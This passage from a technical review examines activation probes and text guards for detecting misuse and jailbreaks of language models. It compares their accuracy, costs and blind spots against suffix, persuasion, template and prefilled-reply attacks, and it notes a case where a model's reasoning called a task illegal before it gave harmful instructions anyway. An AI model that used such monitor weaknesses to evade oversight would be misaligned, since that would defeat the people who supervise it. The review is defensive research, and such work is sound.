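In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the mean, softmax and attention probes did best, and the two kinds of maximum did worse except on one set of medical dialogues. The tasks plausibly explain the difference. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, whereas a request for help with a cyberattack can be a single sentence among a million tokens of code. McKenzie and colleagues' texts also had at most 4,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attention probes were among the best on a dozen public datasets, where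 the training and test texts were similar.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues' probes check only the input to the model, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' probe also scores the reply as the model generates it. Like Anthropic's earlier output classifier, it has to learn to score unfinished replies from labels that describe only the finished text.

Two replies to the request for the burglar's play might both open harmlessly, with the old man making tea. One continues as a moody monologue and is labelled 0, while the other goes on to give a working method and is labelled 1. If such pairs are common and the loss counts every token equally, training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, because half of the replies that begin this way are labelled 1. The probe would then come close to flagging harmless text.

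Cunningham, Wei and colleagues make two changes. The first is to average the logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

As with rolling means, a single spike in the logits is not enough to stop a reply, but harmful text should keep them high for many tokens in a row. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

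The second change is to weight the loss at each position by a softmax of the averaged logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} a_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The sums start at the first position that has a full window. The temperature $\tau$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

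Suppose the play with the working method has an averaged logit of −4 at its first 100 positions, during the tea, and 4 at the next 100. Each later position then has $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the weight of an earlier one. The first 100 positions together have only 0.03% of the total weight, so the probe can score them as harmless with almost no increase in the loss, even though the label is 1.

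In a harmless reply, the same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms. If one position out of 200 has an averaged logit of 4 and the rest have −4, that position gets 94% of the weight and the loss is 3.8. With equal weights, the loss would be 0.04, and training would do little to correct the mistake. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a single high score is enough to stop a reply when the probe is in use. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because the confident low scores in the passage about tea would again count as errors.

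Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that each change helped on its own and that the two together worked best. The combination also beat the loss from the first Constitutional Classifiers. During training, that loss gradually shifts to using the highest score so far in the conversation, with the drawback that the probe ends up learning from only one position at a time.

In use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, $m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old scores fade. The software then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Attention pooling can also run during generation without going back over earlier tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that it is enough to store the current weighted average $A_n$ and the total weight $Z_n$. When token $n+1$ arrives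 with the unnormalised weight $u = e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}$, the new values are

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + u, \qquad A_{n+1} = \frac{Z_n A_n + u\,(v \cdot y_{n+1})}{Z_{n+1}}$$

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) labels the training data more directly, for a small verifier that also reuses the protected model's computation. Another model marks where the unsafe content begins in each unsafe reply, and the verifier learns from labels at sampled positions as well as the final one. If the other model can't find a starting point, the earlier positions are labelled 0 and the end of the reply is still labelled unsafe. Anthropic's loss doesn't need these marks, but the probe has to learn where a reply turns harmful without them.

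### The cost of a probe

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight. With $L$ layers and activations of $d$ numbers, it therefore needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, for which they give 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

A separate guard needs about two operations per parameter for every token. A guard the size of Gemma 3 4B therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

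The figures for Gemma 3 27B appear to be wrong, but correcting them makes no practical difference. Google's *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists 62 layers with a width of 5,376, and McKenzie and colleagues use the same numbers. With these numbers, the probe would need 666,624 operations per token, and the guard about 12,000 times as many. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the smaller model 3.2 billion parameters, excluding its image encoder and its embeddings (the table that converts tokens into vectors). Even if only those parameters count, the guard needs nearly 10,000 times as many operations as the probe.

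Single-layer probes take even less compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate 16,384 operations per token for their attention probe and 16 billion for a guard with 8 billion parameters, about a million times as many. These estimates leave out the part of a guard's compute that grows with the square of the text's length, but by their formula it adds only about 7% at 4,000 tokens.

More elaborate probes require more computation. Meyoyan and Del Corro's largest probe has 35 million parameters, compared with about 100,000 for their simple learned weighting. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, also tried retraining only the protected model's final layer as a detector, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers.

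Measured delays are small, though sometimes larger than the operation counts suggest. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes with 12.6 million parameters ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026), which reads activations during ordinary generation, increased the average response time of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B by 2.34% on 63 harmful prompts.

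All these comparisons leave out the compute needed to produce the activations. That is reasonable for a company that runs the protected model itself, which produces them anyway. An operator who wanted to probe some other model's activations would have to run that model on the whole conversation, which would eliminate the compute saving.

### How many examples a probe needs

Probes can learn from fairly small datasets. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175 examples, of which 1,969 were attacks. Training took little enough compute that they repeated it from 100 random starting points for each design and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about a quarter of the data available for their classifiers and found that more data did not help.

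Training a probe on even a few examples from the setting where it will be used can make it noticeably more accurate. McKenzie and colleagues first trained a probe on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, and it reached an average AUC of 0.91 on real-world datasets. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

Harmful examples may be much scarcer than harmless ones, especially for a new kind of misuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this imbalance in two other tasks, detecting spam e-mails and detecting dishonest answers by a model. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. Using all the negatives gave a higher average AUC. Among the five best probes, the gain was 0.045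 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. The gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives.

Extra negatives may help because thousands of directions can perfectly separate the two classes when there are only a handful of examples, and the extra negatives rule out directions that merely reflect ordinary variation. But the benefit did not carry over well to new material. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the e-mail probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031.

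GPT-4o mini also wrote more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated messages. Probes for larger protected models generally needed fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven.

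It is unclear how far these results apply to misuse. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the cases that the model already answered correctly. Jailbreaks are often designed to make a harmful request look like something else, so a few examples of one attack may be little help in recognizing the next.

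## Predicting refusal, jailbreak success and harmful responses

Unlike the harmfulness of a request, refusal depends on which model receives it. Probes take their input from the protected model, and in some experiments they predict refusals, successful jailbreaks or harmful responses better than guards do. However, the basis for this advantage is narrower than it first appears.

### What activations add to the text

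When a model processes a prompt, the text and the model's weights determine every activation. If $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the activation is $h = f_\theta(x)$. A probe that computes the score $g(h)$ is therefore computing $g(f_\theta(x))$, and a text classifier that contained a copy of the protected model could give the same score. In the notation of information theory, if $Y$ is the outcome,

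$$I(Y; h \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

An activation adds no information about the outcome if the text and the weights are already known. A single activation may even contain less information than the text, because the model can discard details as it processes the text.

An ordinary guard takes the text as input but has no access to the protected model's weights. Its makers could train it on the model's refusals, but it would have to learn the model's behaviour from examples, and it might be too small to imitate the computation behind that behaviour. A probe takes the results of that computation as input. Similarly, two large numbers determine the middle digit of their product, but the digit is much easier to find once the product has been worked out.

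*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning is more likely to succeed when the reasoning contains the relevant information in a form it can use. A probe's advantage over a text classifier is that the model has already put some of the information into a convenient form.

To measure this advantage, a researcher has to train a probe and a text classifier on the same outcomes and test them on the same cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, comparing probes on the last token of the prompt with four classifiers that have no access to activations. The simplest classifier uses only the words of the question. The others use numerical features of the text, and two of them also use the question's subject area or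 an annotator's estimate of its difficulty. If a probe can't beat the best of these classifiers, its accuracy isn't evidence that the activations helped.

Comparing a probe with a ready-made guard is a weaker test. If the probe was trained on the protected model's outcomes and the guard on labels of prompt harm, the probe may predict better because of its labels rather than its access to activations.

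### The limit set by random sampling

Even a perfect reading of the prompt can't always predict the reply, because the software usually draws tokens at random. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$. A detector that must decide before generation can do no better than predict the likelier outcome, so

$$\text{highest possible accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p(x),\, 1 - p(x))\big]$$

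where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. Suppose that half of a set of jailbreak prompts succeed 5% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A detector that knew these probabilities exactly would be right in 95% of cases in the first half and 60% in the second, or 77.5% overall. Its AUC would be 0.81. No probe or guard could do better before the reply began.

It is fairer to judge a detector on how well it predicts each prompt's probability of success. A researcher can sample many replies to each prompt and check whether the prompts that the detector scores at 0.6 succeed about 60% of the time.

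The limit matters more for some models than others, and it disappears if the software always picks the most probable token. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, both complied and refused at appreciable rates under random sampling. The other models tested mostly gave one outcome, so a detector could come much closer to perfect accuracy on models like those.

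Attackers can also repeat a request. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% for 100 attempts. A detector might correctly predict that the next reply will be harmless and still be wrong about whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend on the number of attempts and the method of judging them. With 100 responses to each unchanged request, the success rate was 100% when judged by keyword search and 50% when judged by a language model. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. A study that trains a detector to predict jailbreak success therefore has to state how many attempts it counts and how it judges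 them.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A probe can detect several of the model's computations, which may predict different outcomes. Zhao and colleagues studied two of them in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the few template tokens between the two, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

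For each layer and both tokens, they then averaged the activations separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, which gave a harmful and a harmless reference point. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, most of the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful reference point, and most of the refused harmless ones were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

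Differences in wording may explain part of the reversal, because the groups did not all come from the same datasets. With the full template, the models refused almost every harmful request in the two main datasets, so Zhao and colleagues used a third, Sorry-Bench, to find enough harmful requests that the models answered. Such requests were easier to find without the template tokens, so the requests compared at the two tokens may have differed.

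Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals affected the model differently. After each request they added a question, such as whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that considers a request harmful should therefore give an answer that sounds like agreement. They then shifted the activations of harmless requests along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, measured at the end of the request. This changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting the activations along the corresponding refusal direction, measured at the end of the template, generally left the answer at "No".

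This is good evidence that the signals are at least partly separate, though the two interventions were not identical. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to all tokens because it had almost no effect otherwise.

Some successful jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasion, which gives a respectable-sounding reason for the request, sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A harmfulness probe can therefore detect some jailbreaks that the model fails to refuse, but a high score doesn't mean that the model will refuse or that the jailbreak will fail.

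Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, while their harmfulness signal hardly changed. That stability is useful for finding misuse but is a serious weakness for predicting the response, because nearly the same score accompanied refusal before the training and compliance after it.

### Latent Guard and Llama Guard

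Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It measures whether the activation at the end of the request is more similar to the harmful or the harmless average, and takes the mean over all $L$ layers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\Big]$$

Here $\mu^l$ is an average activation in layer $l$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Latent Guard flags a request if the score is above 0. It needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages.

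The table gives the percentage of test cases that Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 8B classified correctly. The first three columns cover successful jailbreaks, which used machine-optimised suffixes, persuasion or ready-made templates. The last two cover harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered.

| Protected model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Refused harmless | Answered harmful |
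|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

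Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. Suffixes made little difference to either detector. The largest and most consistent gap was on persuasion, where Llama Guard caught at most 17.8% of cases and Latent Guard at least 41.6%. Latent Guard was also better on refused harmless requests for all three models, so it did not get its higher recall simply by flagging everything.

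Llama Guard detected more suffix attacks on Llama 3 and more template attacks on Qwen2 than Latent Guard did, and slightly more of the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered. Latent Guard caught every template attack on the other two models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2, so a probe's performance on one model is weak evidence of how well the same method will work on another.

These tests measure whether the detectors recognise harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, but not whether either detector can predict the outcome. Every jailbreak in the first three columns had succeeded, so a detector that flagged successful and failed attempts equally would do just as well as one that could tell them apart. The results also don't include a false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

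Latent Guard also did much worse on some requests from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, Llama Guard correctly classified 47.2% of unsafe queries and 92.6% of safe ones. The versions of Latent Guard based on Qwen2 and Llama 3 were less accurate on both kinds. The Llama 2 version correctly classified 72.7% of unsafe queries but flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones.

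On a public moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 harmful examples from the same domain raised its recall to between 83% and 95%, which was higher than Llama Guard's in most categories. These figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't measure how many more harmless texts it flagged because of the added examples.

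One plausible reason for the large improvement is that the models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A few examples from a missing category may therefore help a harmfulness probe a lot, while a refusal probe may need them less.

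### Which jailbreak attempts succeed

To predict success, a detector has to separate jailbreaks that work from those that fail. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to do this. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also kept the original requests, giving 10,800 prompts. They gave the prompts to five open-weight models and used an automated grader to decide which responses were harmful. The jailbreak success rates from this grader broadly agreed with those from a second grader.

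The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half the attempts had succeeded, then trained on 80% and tested on the rest, with every attack method in both parts. They also trained probes on all but one of the most successful methods and tested them on the method left out. The table shows the accuracy of the linear probes.

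| Protected model | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on unseen methods | Highest success rate of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | over 60% |

On known jailbreak methods, the probes were good at predicting success before the model had written anything. Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the method, because success rates differed widely between methods. Against Ministral, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best over 90%. If one method succeeded on 90% of requests and another on 10%, a probe that recognised only the method could be right 90% of the time, even if it couldn't tell which requests each method would succeed on.

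The results on unseen methods suggest that the probes relied on features specific to the methods in their training data. Two non-linear probes didn't solve the problem. Their mean accuracies on unseen methods were between 48% and 76%, and neither was consistently better than the linear probe.

Accuracy on unseen methods is hard to interpret, though, because most of these tests used 300 prompts, apparently one method's full set, without balancing successes and failures. Against Llama 3.2, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time. Always predicting failure would therefore have been at least 86% accurate for every method, while the probe averaged 64%. A threshold that suited the balanced training data may have been far too low for a method that rarely worked. The probe could still have ranked the prompts usefully, which accuracy doesn't measure.

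An earlier version of the study avoids this problem. In 2024, under the same title, Kirch, Field and Casper tested probes on Gemma 7B alone and balanced successes and failures within each unseen method. The linear probe's accuracy was 93% on known methods and averaged 64% on unseen ones. Guessing would give 50%, so only a little of what the probe had learned carried over to unseen methods. The activations also clustered by attack method, which makes it more likely that the probe had used the method as a cue.

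Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the activations. The poor transfer is consistent with that, but a probe that only learned to identify familiar methods would also transfer poorly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could test whether the probe predicts success among prompts that all use one familiar method. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same outcomes would show whether the activations were needed. Under either explanation, a probe that predicts the success of known attacks may be little help to an operator when attackers invent a new one.

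### Predicting an answer from the model's reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before answering. A monitor can use this text, or the activations that produced it, to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Randomness in sampling limits how well the prompt alone can predict the answer, and some of that randomness is resolved once the model has written its reasoning.

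Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared activation probes with text-based classifiers. They gave harmful requests from three public benchmarks to open-weight reasoning models whose makers had trained them on mathematics and science problems, without further safety training. After each sentence of reasoning, they had the model produce an answer and used the benchmark's automated evaluator to label it safe or unsafe. The probe was a linear classifier on the last-layer activation at the end of the sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

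Chan and colleagues used several text monitors. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on the same outcomes as the probe, and prompted GPT-4.1-nano to act as a judge. They also ran the benchmarks' own harmfulness evaluators, which were trained to judge answers, on the reasoning, and predicted a harmful answer whenever the reasoning was rated harmful.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

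$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Chan and colleagues computed it for safe answers, so recall is the share of safe answers that a monitor correctly identified. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. Both measures run from 0 to 100. The table compares the probe with the best text monitor on each measure, so the best text monitor can differ between columns.

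| Reasoning model and benchmark | Probe, F1 | Best text, F1 | Probe, area | Best text, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongREJECT | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongREJECT | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongREJECT | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongREJECT | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
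| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongREJECT | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The best-known result, an F1 score of about 70 for the probe and 50 for text classifiers, comes from s1.1-7B. The probe also had a higher F1 score in every other setting, but its lead was often smaller. On the measure that covers all thresholds, it was no better than the best text monitor for three of the models, and it was clearly worse for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its F1 advantage for those models may therefore depend on where each monitor's threshold was set.

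The reasoning text was often misleading. In one example, the model wrote that a task was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave harmful instructions anyway, so a monitor that only looks for harmful reasoning would fail. The text may still have contained the necessary information, since the prompt, the reasoning and the weights determine the activation. ModernBERT is the closest to a fair test of what a text classifier can learn, and its results were erratic. Its F1 score was 65.0 on HarmBench but only 31.9 on SORRY-Bench, where it also varied by about 11 points between training runs. A larger text classifier with more examples might narrow the gap.

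People also found the task difficult. A probe trained on 100 examples beat seven computer science graduate students who judged 60 cases. Students who had first studied those 100 examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews afterwards showed that they had picked up on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe, even with the same 100 examples in its prompt.

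The probe could make useful predictions before the reasoning ended. For s1.1-7B, its F1 score rose from about 50 at the start of the reasoning to 75–80 at the end. After 30 to 40 sentences, a probe could predict the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 score of 50–60. After five sentences or fewer, that score was only 35–40. An operator who stops a reply early therefore saves computation and reduces exposure to harmful text, but makes more mistakes.

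Anwar and colleagues used a similar design in October 2026 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their two text monitors were GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer, larger open-weight model. Neither was trained for the task. The researchers reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe answers and the share of unsafe answers that a monitor classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

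| Benchmark | Probe | Better text monitor | Probe after training | Better text monitor after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.4% | 63.8% | 80.2% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 74.1% | 68.1% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 68.5% | 64.5% | 73.6% | 69.8% |

The last two columns show the results after Anwar and colleagues trained the reasoning model to reveal more about its answers in its written reasoning. The training rewarded reasoning that made the model's own answer more probable than other reasoning for the same prompt did, and it used no safety labels or feedback from a monitor. Both kinds of monitor improved, and the probe's lead shrank on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on SORRY-Bench. The size of a probe's advantage therefore depends partly on how the protected model expresses its reasoning.

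The follow-up also shows why F1 scores from different studies are hard to compare. On StrongREJECT, the untrained model's probe scored an F1 of 80.0, far above the 56.3 that Chan and colleagues reported for the same model and benchmark. But about 69% of answers in the follow-up were safe, compared with a minority in the earlier study. If the test cases had the same share of safe answers, labelling every answer safe would give an F1 of about 82. The probe's balanced accuracy of 74.1% is better evidence that it had learned to predict whether answers would be safe.

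Harmful answers are hardest to detect when the reasoning before them looks safe. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tested two detectors on 508 such cases at a false positive rate of 5%. An ordinary probe caught 38.4%, and a classifier that tracked how the probe's signal changed during the reasoning caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to activations helped with some misleading reasoning, but both detectors missed more than half of the harmful answers, even at a false positive rate that would be high for ordinary traffic.

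All of these experiments tested fairly small open-weight models on requests from safety benchmarks, most or all of which were harmful. They show that activations can help distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer once a harmful request has arrived, but they provide little evidence about how many ordinary conversations the same probe would flag.

### The first tokens of the reply

A detector can also run after the reply has begun. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) described a linear probe on the first few generated tokens, intended for attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the study's empirical results unsupported. These include the high detection rates and a test that had seemed to count against the probe, in which it reportedly still flagged nine of ten cases after a harmless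 question had replaced the harmful one. Neither result is now evidence for or against such probes.

According to the note, a theoretical argument in the paper still holds. Some defences compare an activation in one layer with a reference for harmless activations and step in when the two differ too much. The argument is that such a defence can't catch an attack whose activation matches the reference, which is true almost by definition. The study's evidence on how often real attacks produce such activations came from the faulty experiments.

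*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* provides some evidence independent of Mitra's. It recorded activations at the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 10th tokens in the three models that sometimes complied and sometimes refused. In some of these models, a linear probe could predict from the activations whether the model would comply or refuse.

When a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes complies with it, a detector that sees only the prompt can't distinguish the two cases. A probe that also has access to the first tokens of the reply can, but an exchange classifier can read those tokens too, and text alone is enough to recognize a refusal that starts with "Sorry". The useful test would compare a probe with a text classifier trained on the same unfinished replies.

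## Comparisons by Anthropic and Google DeepMind on misuse detection

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a test of probes on their own commercial models. Both tests measure how well detectors recognise harmful requests or exchanges, rather than whether the protected model will refuse.

### Anthropic's test on weapons questions

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their linear probe with two text-based guards on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe was trained on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had fine-tuned one guard from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third as large. All three detectors scored each reply together with its prompt, and none had been trained on exchanges from the same red-teamers.

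An automated grader classified each complete reply as harmful or not. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged the exchange. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller guard and almost as few as against the Haiku guard. The probe presumably missed a larger share of the harmful replies than this, because many attempts would have produced nothing harmful. If a tenth of the replies were harmful, for example, the probe would have missed 14% of them.

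The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did, which would matter to users such as chemistry students. The researchers had set the thresholds to give equal false positive rates on WildChat, where most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so those rates did not reflect this difference. If the researchers had instead set the thresholds to flag equal shares of harmless science questions, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and might have missed more attacks.

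Three details of the set-up limit what the result shows about new attacks. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long conversations. They also counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came after some harmful text had appeared, which they acknowledge may understate the attacks' success rate. Finally, the attacks were a fixed collection. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming programmes had tested text-based guards, so the attackers had probably looked for wording that fooled those guards and had no reason to try to fool a probe.

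The probe was not entirely independent of text-based guards either, because its training labels were scores between 0 and 1 from another text classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. These soft labels can give a small classifier more information than yes-or-no labels, because they also indicate which cases are borderline. They seem to have made little difference in this experiment, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got similar performance with the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data.

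### Combining the probe with a guard

A probe that is slightly worse than a guard can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how far the detectors agreed by computing the Spearman rank correlation between their scores on the red-team exchanges. This correlation is 1 if two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and the Haiku guard than between the two guards.

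Averaging two detectors helps more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose that the errors in two detectors' logits have the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, it reduces it by 35%.

The researchers combined pairs of detectors with a weighted average of their logits:

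$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

Far fewer attacks succeeded against the probe and the Haiku guard together than against either alone. Adding the smaller guard to the Haiku guard helped only modestly, although that pair took more compute to run than the probe and the Haiku guard.

They chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair by minimising attack success on the test exchanges, so all the combined results are likely to be somewhat better than they would be on new attacks. This bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku guard, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

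It is less clear why adding the probe to the Haiku guard helped more than adding the smaller guard. The probe was more accurate than the smaller guard, so it would probably have helped more even if its errors had been just as correlated with the Haiku guard's. Random noise in a detector's scores also lowers their rank correlation with another detector's scores. Anthropic says in its summary that the probe appears to detect things the guard can't, and vice versa. That may be right, but the probe also differed from the guards in its labels, its simple linear form and the size of the model behind it, and any of these could lower the correlation.

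Some earlier evidence points in the same direction. *Activation Monitoring* (2024), a workshop paper, reported that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and recommended using both. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used detectors that need little compute to decide which prompts to pass to a second detector that needs more. The combination sometimes did slightly better than the second detector did when run on every prompt. They suggest that the first detector screened out many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake, but few of the harmful prompts that the second would have caught.

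They also warn that this advantage might not hold against a determined attacker. An attacker who can get a low score from the low-compute detector also avoids being checked by the high-compute one.

### The arrangement that Anthropic built

Anthropic's production system uses the probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the guard:

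$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}$$

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in 100 would have ended in a refusal. The probe's threshold for escalation is therefore much looser than the one in the comparison with the guards, where it flagged 0.1% of conversations. A false alarm from the probe usually adds only some computation.

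Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers all refused queries, including any real misuse that the system caught.

Adding the probe mainly reduces computation compared with using guards alone. An earlier Anthropic system screened traffic with the smaller guard and escalated about 10% of it to the Haiku guard. That system required about eight times as much computation as the one with the probe, but it refused slightly less traffic (0.036%).

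It is uncertain whether the probe also made the system harder to jailbreak. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 against the one with the two guards. But if the systems had been equally robust, red-teamers would still have found at most one of the six vulnerabilities in the smaller campaign about half the time.

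### Google DeepMind's test on cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid in this field because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers compared probes, which used Flash's activations and judged only the input, with three prompted judges: Flash itself, the smaller Flash Lite and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried eight other prompts for the judges, but none reduced both false positives and misses.

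The test sets included ordinary coding requests, harmless cybersecurity questions and several kinds of attack. To compare detectors with one number, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the different sets:

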